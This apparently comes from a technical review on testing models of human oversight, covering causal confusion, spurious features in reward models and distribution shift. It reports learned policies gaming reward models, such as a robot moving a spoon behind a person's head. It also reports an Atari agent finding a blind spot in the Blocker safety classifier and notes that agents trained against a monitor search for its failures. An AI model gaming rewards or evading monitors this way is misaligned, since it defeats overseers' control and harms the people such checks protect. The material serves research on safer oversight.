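On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also identified them, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of questions for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. In the Atari games, running the policies improved the scores, but asking the expert did not. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute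 for the game score.

The method works best when each input describes one thing. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs mathematically lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with 30 trial runs and from −140 to −165 with 20 questions to the expert. For camera images, the researchers first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers.

A tester can adapt this to an intervention model by training several versions, each with random features hidden, and finding the moments where their predictions differ most. In the warehouse, a version that relies on the door and one that ignores it would make different predictions when the robot is near the door and its path is clear. The tester could stage such moments with no forklift present and see whether the overseer stops the robot.

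### Confounding or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) disagree with this account in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that these experiments have no confounder because the learner can observe all the variables. With unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, simple imitation would learn the right behaviour even with the brake light in view.

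They attribute the failures to *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use. In driving, feedback causes the shift. The expert rarely brakes without a reason, so the training data contain few examples of needless braking. When the learner brakes needlessly, the brake light comes on and leads it to keep braking, so it ends up in a situation it hardly saw in training.

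If a learner makes such errors at rate *ε* over *T* steps, the number of errors can grow in proportion to *T*²*ε* instead of *Tε*. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, that is up to 25 errors instead of 0.5.

Spencer and colleagues also ran simple imitation on seven common benchmarks, with 25 demonstrations each. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554, and −107.8 on MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6. The benchmarks appear to be the ordinary tasks, without the previous action added. They also report reasonable results from repeating de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimisation and different models, but the table does not show those scores separately.

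Spencer and colleagues have the better case on the definition, since a brake light that the learner can see is not a hidden cue. Their explanation also fits the fact that some of de Haan and colleagues' learners caught up when they had more demonstrations. The learners that never caught up don't refute it, because more demonstrations by the same skilled expert may still leave out the situations that follow a mistake. But the experiments do show that a low error on held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee good behaviour, which neither side disputes.

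Spencer and colleagues accept that a variable the learner can't observe would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. This suggests that a tester can distinguish the two explanations by adding data from many more situations, including ones where the suspect feature and the real reason don't occur together, and retraining a flexible model. In the driving example, the model can then learn to brake for pedestrians and ignore the light. In the warehouse, data from sites where forklifts use other entrances would stop the model from relying on the door. But the model still couldn't detect when the alarm was sounding, so its prediction would return to an average of 6.4% for all clear paths.

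A more direct observation is to set the suspect feature at random. Without confounding, the expert acts the same way in a given situation whether the feature arose naturally or someone set it:

P(*I* = 1 | *O*) = P(*I* = 1 | do(*O*))

If the tester digitally inserted the loading door into the robot's view at random moments, the overseer would stop the robot in 6.4% of the clear-path moments with an inserted door. In the log, the rate with the door in view is 42%. This difference suggests a hidden cue, and a larger log from the same site would not eliminate the difference. For the brake light, the two probabilities would be equal after the tester accounted for the pedestrians and everything else the driver could see.

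### Cost and reward models that fail when a policy optimises them

A cost model raises another problem, because training a policy on it will push the policy towards whatever the model rates as harmless. The closest evidence comes from reward models, which estimate how good a behaviour is instead of how harmful. Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of recorded attempts at a task (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). They used a known reward function to determine which attempt was better, so they could check what each model had learned.

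The three main tasks used simulated robot arms. In Reacher, the arm had to touch a target. In Feeding, it had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it had to scratch a spot on a person's arm. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons for each task, which are all the possible pairs from 324 attempts. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

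| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward given to the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward given to the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show a useful check for any cost or reward model. In each task, the learned reward was higher for the policy that did worse. Poor policy training therefore can't explain the failures, because the policy had found behaviour that earned a higher learned reward than success did. If the learned reward had been higher for the policy that did better, the tester would have suspected the policy's training instead.

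In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun at high speed. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the arm spun at speeds that were rare in that data. When Tien and colleagues removed features that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, the policy improved greatly, almost in proportion to the number of features removed, while accuracy on new comparisons rose only slightly.

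The same treatment did not help in Feeding, because the true reward depended on the misleading feature. The observation included the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, which is positive on one side of the face and negative on the other. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so a smaller value usually meant that the spoon was closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward smaller values without limit, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing the feature would have hidden the mouth's position relative to the spoon.

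Moving the spoon behind the head in an edited input would have exposed the error, because the reward should fall. Tien and colleagues instead found it with a *saliency map*, which shows how the model's output changes when each input changes slightly. The effect of the signed difference should have reversed once the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant. Saliency maps are quick to make, but they describe only small changes around the inputs the tester chose.

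Tien and colleagues also tested reward models that lack information the preferences depend on. When they hid the food in the Feeding task from the reward model, the success rate of the resulting policy dropped from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the robot could do the task without seeing the food, and the failure came from the reward model. Of their experiments, this is the closest to a case where an overseer responds to a cue the agent can't observe.

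*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks with deliberate false clues. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when it stops. Most good attempts end with the agent standing at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. An agent trained on that reward can earn it by standing still anywhere.

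IMPEC selects the recorded attempts with the highest uncertainty and ranks them, which yields many additional comparisons. It failed in 2 of 25 test runs, compared with 6 of 25 for ordinary preference learning. This difference is suggestive but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). On the six tasks, the p-values for IMPEC's improvement in average score ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, and only one was below 0.05.

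More data also helped. Chen and colleagues gave the ordinary method 900 comparisons, six times as many as IMPEC's initial set, and still saw some failures. With 1,500 comparisons, the ordinary method's results varied about as little as IMPEC's. This supports collecting more data when the observation contains the real reason, as it did in these tasks. But the extra comparisons help only if some of them separate the clue from the goal, for example by including an attempt in which the agent stands still in the wrong place.

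### Reward models for language models

Spurious features remain common in the reward models used to train language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models with edited answers. For school mathematics questions, it compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, and then with a longer version of the same correct answer. Lengthening raised the average correct answer from 171 words to 477. Length should make no difference, since both versions are right.

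The oldest type of model chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer expressed with doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt.

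Other studies found similar problems using different probes. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searches a dataset for features that predict the labels. In one part of a standard benchmark of human preferences, length and formatting dominated the results, and nine of the ten strongest features did not concern particular words. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model built from named qualities, each with a visible weight. The weight for flattering the user was positive, even though the written principles behind the preferences discourage flattery. A tester who can build a cost model this way can spot a weight with the wrong sign without editing anything.

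*BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. Testers could similarly select moments from an intervention log when the suspect feature would wrongly predict the overseer's decision, such as when the loading door is in view and the overseer lets the robot continue. Even a sound model will usually score worse on these moments, so testers should compare its score with those of other models on the same moments.

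Correcting one feature can shift the problem to another. Fein and colleagues tried removing a feature from inside the model without retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations for answers with the feature and for answers without it, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction *p*. They then removed the part of each activation *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

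This reduced the effects of length, expressed doubt and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked less well for flattery and preference for a particular model's writing style, which a single direction did not capture.

However, good benchmark accuracy does not prove that such a correction has worked. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on answer length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The result held over four training runs, but these used only one language model and one reward model.

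A simple correction shows why ordinary tests miss this. The tester estimates how strongly the reward *R* depends on a feature *φ* in the test data, and subtracts that contribution:

*R*′ = *R* − *gφ*

The dependence on *φ*, measured on the same data, is now zero by construction. But a policy trained on *R*′ will produce behaviour that differs from the test data, and the reward for that behaviour may still depend on *φ* or related features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another feature and an overcorrection can all give identical results on the original test data, even if the tester knows the true reward there. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out the last two.

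They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring several features of the results as well as correctness. Similarly, a tester who removes the door from the warehouse cost model would train a robot on the corrected model in a simulator. The tester would then check whether the robot avoids the yellow floor markings instead, and whether it still avoids collisions.

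### Robot policies

Robots that act on camera images and written instructions also take shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites studies of their internal workings, which found that the instruction has little influence when the scene already determines what the robot usually does. If a robot has only ever picked up the cup on a particular table, it may reach for the cup whatever the instruction. More data helps only if it adds the missing variety, such as different instructions for the same table. Removing an input can also help, but the robot may need it for other tasks. One method the paper reviews therefore drops the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed.

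Tests for these policies increasingly look for two kinds of error: changing the action when something irrelevant to the task changes, and keeping it the same when relevant evidence changes. *PerturBot* (2026) introduces a score that covers both and that a tester can calculate from recorded data without running the robot. Earlier measures checked only for the first error, so a policy could do well by ignoring its input.

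Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds short written explanations to people's choices between robot behaviours, so that the reward model learns from more than the choices alone. If an intervention log included an explanation such as "I heard a forklift", the tester would also know that the real reason was not a feature in the camera image.

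## Testing the model in new conditions

Editing an image can show that an intervention model relies on the colour of the floor, but it can't show how many interventions the model would miss elsewhere as a result. Measuring that requires *off-distribution* data, which comes from conditions with a different mix of situations from the training data, such as a new site or a changed policy.

### Yellow floor markings at two sites

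Suppose the warehouse robot's camera shows yellow floor markings in 80% of the moments with a forklift alarm and in 10% of the others. The markings are equally common on clear and cluttered paths, and the overseer ignores them. They appear in 13.5% of all moments (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10), and an alarm is sounding in 29.6% of those (0.04 / 0.135). An intervention model trained here learns these probabilities for a clear path:

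- Yellow markings: 0.296 × 0.90 + 0.704 × 0.02 = 0.28, or 28%.
- No markings: 0.012 × 0.90 + 0.988 × 0.02 = 0.03, or 3%.

The company then sends the robot and the overseer to a second site, where alarms and markings are as common as before but floor colour is unrelated to alarms. The overseer stops the robot in 6.4% of clear-path moments, whether or not the floor is yellow. The model predicts more than four times the true rate on yellow floors and less than half the true rate elsewhere.

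The table compares the model's scores at the two sites with those of a model that ignores the markings. In the last two rows, each model raises an alert when its predicted probability of an intervention is at least 25%.

| | Training site | New site | Model that ignores the markings, either site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Log loss | 0.283 | 0.345 | 0.317 |
| Interventions missed | 18% | 38% | 44% |
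| False alerts in 10,000 moments | 2,120 | 2,350 | 1,340 |

At the new site, the two models have the same AUC because the model that uses the markings still ranks every cluttered path above every clear one, and floor colour only shuffles the order within each group at random. A tester who looked only at ranking would conclude that the markings do no harm, even though they make the log loss worse.

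An overall calibration check would miss the problem too. The predictions for clear paths still average 6.4%, since the errors on yellow and unmarked floors cancel out. If half the new floor were yellow, the errors would not cancel, and the average would be 15.5%. The tester should compare predicted and actual rates separately for each value of a suspect feature. This doesn't need much data. In 100 clear-path moments with yellow markings, the model predicts 28 stops, but the overseer would make about six.

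Log loss can be misleading within a group. On clear paths with yellow markings, it falls from 0.594 to 0.390 at the new site, although the predictions there are furthest from the truth. It falls because stops on those paths are rarer at the new site, and so easier to predict. The 0.390 should be compared with 0.238, the log loss of a model that predicts the correct 6.4% chance of a stop.

### Choosing what to hold out

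A tester can hold out sites, overseers, periods or versions of the agent's policy. Each one tests something different:

| Held out | What a lower score may mean |
|---|---|
| A whole site | The model relies on local features, or hidden cues differ between sites. |
| An overseer | People differ in caution or react to different things. |
| A later period | The work, the equipment or the overseer's expectations have changed. |
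| A newer policy | The agent reaches unfamiliar situations, or the overseer trusts it more or less. |

It is best to change the overseer, the policy and the site one at a time. If all three are new, any of them could have caused a lower score.

Even a carefully planned split may not isolate one cause. BATON held out drivers in one test and vehicle models in another. When predicting that a driver would switch the assistance on, its model scored 0.236 on new drivers and 0.360 on new vehicle models, and the paper concluded that new drivers were the harder test. But few people drove more than one vehicle model, so holding out a vehicle model also held out nearly all of its drivers. The gap may instead reflect which drivers happened to be in each test set. Five drivers account for 31% of the driving time, so a few people can have a large effect on the result.

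To guard against this, the tester can repeat the test, holding out different sites or overseers each time, and report the range of scores along with the share of moments in each test that had an intervention.

Some predictors lose much more accuracy than others in new conditions. *SAFE* (2025) compares methods of predicting failure in robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In simulation, a small neural network trained on the robot policy's internal features had an average AUC of 0.823 on tasks from its training data and 0.770 on new tasks. The average for a simpler method, which measured how close those features were to those from past successes and failures, fell from 0.803 to 0.675. In one of the four settings, the simpler method's AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

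The two methods were almost equally good on familiar tasks, so a test on those tasks alone would not have shown which to use elsewhere. The exact size of each drop is uncertain because each split held out only one or three tasks per benchmark, and the averages come from three splits.

### Collecting and scoring fresh labels

A held-out site needs its own labels. In the warehouse, the overseer can provide them by supervising the robot as usual or by judging full recordings, including sound. The tester should randomly choose which moments to label and hide the model's predictions from the overseer.

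If the overseer labels recordings from the new site, the tester should have the same person label some recordings from the training site too. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an effect of the labelling method for an effect of the site.

If interventions are rare, the tester may want to add moments with high predicted probabilities. This will find more false alerts, but missed interventions are among the moments with low probabilities, so some of the sample has to come from there. If the overseer labels 300 random moments that the model rated as safe and would not have intervened in any of them, the true intervention rate among such moments could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

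Testers should not label a moment as dangerous merely because it looks unfamiliar. *EqC* (2026) notes that a robot may handle an unfamiliar scene well and fail in an ordinary one, for example because an object slips. A detector of unfamiliar scenes will therefore prompt needless takeovers. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reduces such false alarms by alerting only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's actions are also uncertain. It still predicted 91% of failures.

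The tester should count missed interventions at the threshold chosen on the training data, because choosing a new one would hide how the model performs on its first day at the new site. The count also needs a limit on false alarms. With one false alarm allowed per hour of driving, a model from Wang and colleagues detected 28% of takeovers by new drivers. It detected at most 2% without the driver's pedal and steering inputs and with windows that ended before the takeover.

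*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a warning model can rank steps well and still be of limited use. Mahato and Ren fitted a warning model to the internal activations of OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed episodes, the warning model distinguished the last steps before a failure from other steps with an AUC of 0.972. When they instead shifted the image to imitate a shaking camera, the same model's AUC was 0.689.

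The higher figure is probably optimistic, because the training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. With an undisturbed camera, the model averaged 3.32 warnings per episode. Some warnings were inevitable, since the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in those same episodes. Some may have been justified, as the robot failed in 43% of undisturbed episodes. But an operator who received that many warnings might well start to ignore them.

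A new condition must also contain enough positive cases. Mahato and Ren tried changing the colours of the image, but the robot did not fail once in 100 episodes, so they could not calculate an AUC. This is odd because the same robot failed 43 times out of 100 with normal colours. An unexpected change like this is a reason to check the recordings before interpreting any score.

### How the agent's learning changes the data

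The agent's policy partly determines what appears in the log. A robot that often drives into clutter produces many examples of the overseer stopping it there. Once it learns to avoid clutter, those examples become rare, and the robot spends more time in places that the training data hardly covers. An intervention model can therefore become outdated even if the site and the overseer stay the same.

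If the overseer's decisions depend only on the observation *O* and the proposed action *A*, learning changes how often each situation occurs but not the probability of an intervention in a given situation. With a hidden cue *z*, that probability can change too:

P(*I* = 1 | *O*, *A*) = Σ_z P(*I* = 1 | *O*, *A*, *z*) · P(*z* | *O*, *A*)

The first factor on the right is the overseer's rule. The second is how often the cue accompanies a given observation and action, which can depend on the site and on where the policy takes the robot. Suppose the warehouse robot learns a faster route that forklifts also use. Clear paths look the same to the robot as before, but an alarm now sounds on more of them, so the overseer stops the robot more often than the model predicts.

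If an agent is trained against the model and gains from actions that the overseer would block, its trial and error amounts to a search for situations where the model fails to block them.

### Human oversight in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2017 study. They wanted to train agents to play Atari games without a single catastrophe. The catastrophe they chose was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner, usually by touching the Coyote that chases the player.

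Training had three phases:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers did this work.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier, which they called the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to try to avoid missing any catastrophe, at the cost of some needless blocks.
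3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

The researchers also tested the Pong Blocker on agents that had not produced its training data. Some had different network designs or settings, and one used a different learning algorithm. Another had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes by entering the forbidden area, which made it a particularly strong test because it repeatedly tried the actions that a careful agent avoids. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe without preventing any of these agents from mastering the game. However, the task was easy because the paddle's position on the screen determined the right answer.

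For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with penalties but did not block their actions after the human phase. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A tester therefore can't assume that the data stop changing once the agent's score levels off.

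In Road Runner, an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker apparently misclassified this position, which looked different from the others.

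The researchers then went through the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rates were:

| | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

A model's failure in new conditions does not prove that the overseer used information missing from the image. When the first Blocker failed, the Coyote and the Road Runner were both on the screen, and correcting the labels cut deaths by 95% without any new input.

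The remaining deaths probably reflect poor coverage. Saunders and colleagues say the training set was too small for the more varied catastrophes in this game. The experiment cannot fully separate the two causes, because an agent in a new training run might not have found the same corner. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other weaknesses in an even earlier version of the Blocker.

**Labelling time for later versions.** The Pong Blocker learned from about 120 labelled catastrophes. At first, one frame in 166 was a catastrophe, and the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, so collecting the labels took about four hours. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, and they occurred in only about one frame in 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days. A tester who wants to check an intervention model on a well-trained agent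 can avoid this delay by using an agent that seeks out catastrophes, as in Pong, if it can act in a simulator or another place where nobody can get hurt.

### Telling poor coverage from a hidden cue

When a model does worse in new conditions, the tester can look for the cause in five steps:

1. **Relabel.** A reviewer with access to the full recording checks the training labels near the model's errors, and the tester refits the model. If this removes most of the errors, the labels were at fault.
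2. **Swap overseers.** The original overseer and the new one judge the same moments from both sites. If they disagree at both, the model may have failed because the new overseer has a different standard.
3. **Separate familiar from unfamiliar moments.** Errors on moments unlike any in the training data suggest poor coverage. Errors on familiar-looking moments suggest that the same observation now leads to different decisions.
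4. **Add data from the new conditions and retrain.** If coverage was the problem, the model improves until it predicts the new moments about as well as it predicted the old ones.
5. **Add the suspected cue.** If a hidden cue caused the failure, recording it should close the gap between the two sites.

Relabelling comes first because wrong labels in the training data can be mistaken for a hidden cue in the third step. If the old labels are wrong and the new ones are right, the same observation will seem to lead to different decisions at the two sites.

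Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, provide a calculation for the third step. They define a shared mix of cases, *S*, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both the old and the new data. Write *L* for the average loss in each dataset, and *L*(*S*) for the loss after reweighting that dataset to match *S*. The increase in loss then has three parts:

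*L*_new − *L*_old = [*L*_old(*S*) − *L*_old] + [*L*_new(*S*) − *L*_old(*S*)] + [*L*_new − *L*_new(*S*)]

The first part is large if the new data contain more of the familiar cases that were already hard. The second is large if the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed. The third is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

To find the weights, the tester trains a classifier to guess which site each moment came from. With equal numbers of moments from both sites, each moment's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the other site. A moment that could have come from only one site therefore gets almost no weight in *S*.

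In the floor-marking example, every combination of path and colour is equally common at both sites, so the classifier can do no better than guessing and all the weights are equal. The first and third parts are zero, and the second accounts for the whole increase in log loss, 0.345 − 0.283 = 0.062. If the new site had contained a ramp unlike anything at the old site, and the model had failed only there, the third part would have accounted for the increase.

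Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data by creating problems whose cause they knew. The model predicted whether a person had a job:

| Problem they created | Where most of the loss fell | Remedy | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out education, trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland | Changed relationship | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | Rare or unseen cases | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
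| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under | Harder familiar cases | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

The first row is the closest to a hidden cue. People tend to be more educated in Maryland than in West Virginia, so people who looked the same to the model had different chances of being employed depending on their state. With education included, the model was as accurate in Maryland as the original had been in West Virginia (70%). The gap between the two states closed, which is stronger evidence that education caused it than better accuracy in Maryland alone would be, because a useful feature can improve predictions everywhere.

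The same reasoning applies to the warehouse. When the tester retrains the model on plenty of data from the new site, its log loss there levels off at 0.317, so more data does not lower it to the training site's 0.283. If the tester then adds a recording of the alarm, the log loss falls to 0.207 at both sites.

A changed relationship can indicate a hidden cue, but Cai and colleagues note that it can also come from measurement errors or changes in people's behaviour, so the tester should first compare overseers. Camera images add another difficulty, because the classifier needs a simplified set of features, and a visible cue missing from that set will look hidden. Raters who see only the feed can help with this.

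**Failures in small groups.** A small drop in a model's average accuracy can hide a serious failure in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, but may do much worse for one group of patients. The paper's method tests whether any group above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy, either because its mix of cases changed or because the relationship between the features and the outcome did. It then tests which features could account for the loss.

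In that second stage, a feature remains a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. A small sample may rule out very little, so a long list of possible explanations could just mean that the tester needs more data. For an intervention log, the tester should set the minimum group size low enough to include rare dangers. If forklift alarms sound in 5% of moments and the minimum is 10%, the test could miss a failure that occurs only where forklifts cross.

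Good performance at a new site does not rule out a hidden cue either. The model that ignores floor markings has the same log loss at both warehouses, 0.317, because alarms are equally common at both. It would pass every test in this section without any information about the alarm. The tester would need a site where alarms are more or less common to reveal the cue, such as the busy site described earlier. The overseer there stops the robot on 10.8% of clear paths, but the model would still predict 6.4%.

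## Deciding what to do with the result

How a company should respond to a hidden cue depends on whether the cue is related to harm and whether the company could give it to the agent. The table gives an action for each pattern of results. Several patterns can occur in the same log.

| Explanation | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The test had too little power | It misses planted cues of the size that matters | Draw no conclusion, keep the current supervision and collect more data |
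| The model is too weak | Its score still rises with more data or capacity, or feed-only raters reproduce stops that it missed | Add data or capacity and repeat the tests |
| Overseers differ | Adding the overseer's identity improves predictions | Model each overseer separately |
| The hidden cue is unrelated to harm | On replay, harm is equally common whether or not the overseer stepped in | Treat those interventions as noise |
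| A sensor or a longer history can supply the cue | Adding it improves predictions on held-out episodes | Give it to the agent's policy |
| Nothing available can supply the cue | Overseers agree beyond what the observation predicts, and harm on replay is more common where they stepped in | Keep the human, or restrict where the learned model acts |
| The model relies on a spurious feature | Editing the feature changes the prediction, although the overseer ignores it | Remove the feature, or collect data that break the correlation |

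The tester should check the test's statistical power first, because removing the overseer too early could cause an injury, which is worse than paying a few more weeks of wages. The tester should then check the model's quality, since a better model is usually cheaper than a new sensor.

**Differing overseers.** A model trained on pooled data from several overseers predicts their average, which may be wrong for each of them. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) therefore models each human decision-maker with a separate decision rule. Separate models don't determine whose standard the robot should follow, but replaying the blocked actions can help with that choice by showing whether a more cautious overseer's extra stops prevent any harm.

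Adding a microphone would not change how often a robot that imitates the warehouse overseer stops on clear paths, but it would raise the share of its stops that coincide with an alarm from 5% to 70%. The policy itself has to receive the sound, so the company may need a new log that includes it. A longer history is easier to add, but the model may then copy the overseer's last action, so the tester should repeat the checks for spurious features.

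Removing a spurious feature works only if the agent can do the task without it. In the robot-feeding task, the robot also needed the misleading feature to locate the mouth, so a better remedy is to add data in which the spoon approaches from other directions. If a hidden cue created the correlation, as the alarm did in the loading-door example, the agent still can't observe that cue after the feature is removed.

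### Keeping a human where the cue matters

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* also describes a rule that sends each case to either a person or the learned policy, accounting for the cost of the person's time. The rule uses only the recorded features, so in the warehouse it couldn't call the overseer when an alarm sounds, but it could call the overseer to places where alarms are common.

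Take the version of the warehouse in which 90% of alarms sound while the loading door is in view. Driving on along a clear path leads to harm with probability 0.50 during an alarm and 0.01 otherwise, as in the replay example. Without an overseer, the harm rates on clear paths would be:

- Door in view: 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.23, or 23%.
- Door not in view: 0.0056 × 0.50 + 0.9944 × 0.01 = 0.013, or 1.3%.

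An overseer who watches the robot only near the door would cover 90% of the alarms in 10% of the time. This arrangement fails if forklifts start using another entrance, so the company should review it whenever the forklifts' routes change.

### Using earlier history as an instrument

Some methods correct a learner's estimates without recording the hidden variable. Many use an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through the input being studied and is unrelated to the hidden variable. In an example from *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, fuel costs change the price of an air ticket but affect sales only through that price. In a warehouse test area, randomly ignoring the stop button would create an instrument for the effect of stopping.

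Shao and colleagues use the agent's earlier history. They write the recorded action of an expert as:

*aₜ* = π(*sₜ*, *uₜ*) + *εₜ*

Here *sₜ* is the observed state, *uₜ* is what only the expert knows, and *εₜ* is noise that nobody sees, such as a gust of wind. The noise also affects the recorded states, so ordinary imitation mistakes part of it for the expert's intention. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from *k* steps ago is unrelated to the noise now. The history up to that point, *hₜ₋ₖ*, then contains no information about the current noise, and the best policy based on the full history *hₜ* satisfies:

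E[*aₜ* − π_h(*hₜ*) | *hₜ₋ₖ*] = 0

The policy's errors average to zero among cases with the same early history. The algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the next *k* steps from the early history. It then trains the policy on these generated steps instead of the recorded ones, to break the link with the noise.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated walking robots. The robots had to match a changing target speed that the expert knew but the data omitted. Each method learned from 40 expert runs of 500 steps. Ordinary imitation did little better than random actions in the pricing task, even with access to history. A method that handled the noise but ignored the expert's extra knowledge did better, and DML-IL did best on all four tasks. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and in the pricing task it had almost disappeared when the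 noise lasted 20 steps.

The user has to supply *k*. In a further experiment the true value was 10, and the researchers gave the algorithm smaller ones. On this scale, 1 is the expert's score without noise and 0 is the score of random actions:

| Assumed *k* | Half Cheetah (walking robot) | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
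| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A value that is too large is still valid but weakens the instrument. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot confirm the right value, although some tests can indirectly reveal a bad one.

The method is poorly suited to an intervention log. It assumes that noise is added to the action, which makes sense for a steering angle but not for a yes-or-no decision to stop. It can also recover the expert's knowledge only if the history contains evidence of it. In the walking tasks, the researchers rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that the learner could infer that speed. The warehouse camera records no evidence of an alarm before the overseer reacts. The overseer's earlier stops would be evidence, but the overseer no longer makes any once the robot drives alone.

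### Retraining on the agent's own actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a share trader with private information, who buys before the price rises and sells before it falls, so every trade makes a profit. A model trained on these trades without the private information learns that any trade is profitable. When the model picks a trade itself, it still predicts a profit, although its own choice carries no information about the price. The paper calls this an *auto-suggestive delusion*, a term from earlier work. Similarly, a model trained on the warehouse log underestimates the risk of driving on.

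Their remedy is to retrain the model on its own actions and the real results. They tested this on a game where the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game, and the other five varied at random. The training data came from experts who knew the full code. They measured the delusion by how far the model's predicted chance of the lock opening differed from the true chance. Retraining reduced this measure from 1.386 to 0.177, but it hardly changed the model's accuracy at finding the code, which went from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model still lacked the experts' knowledge of the code.

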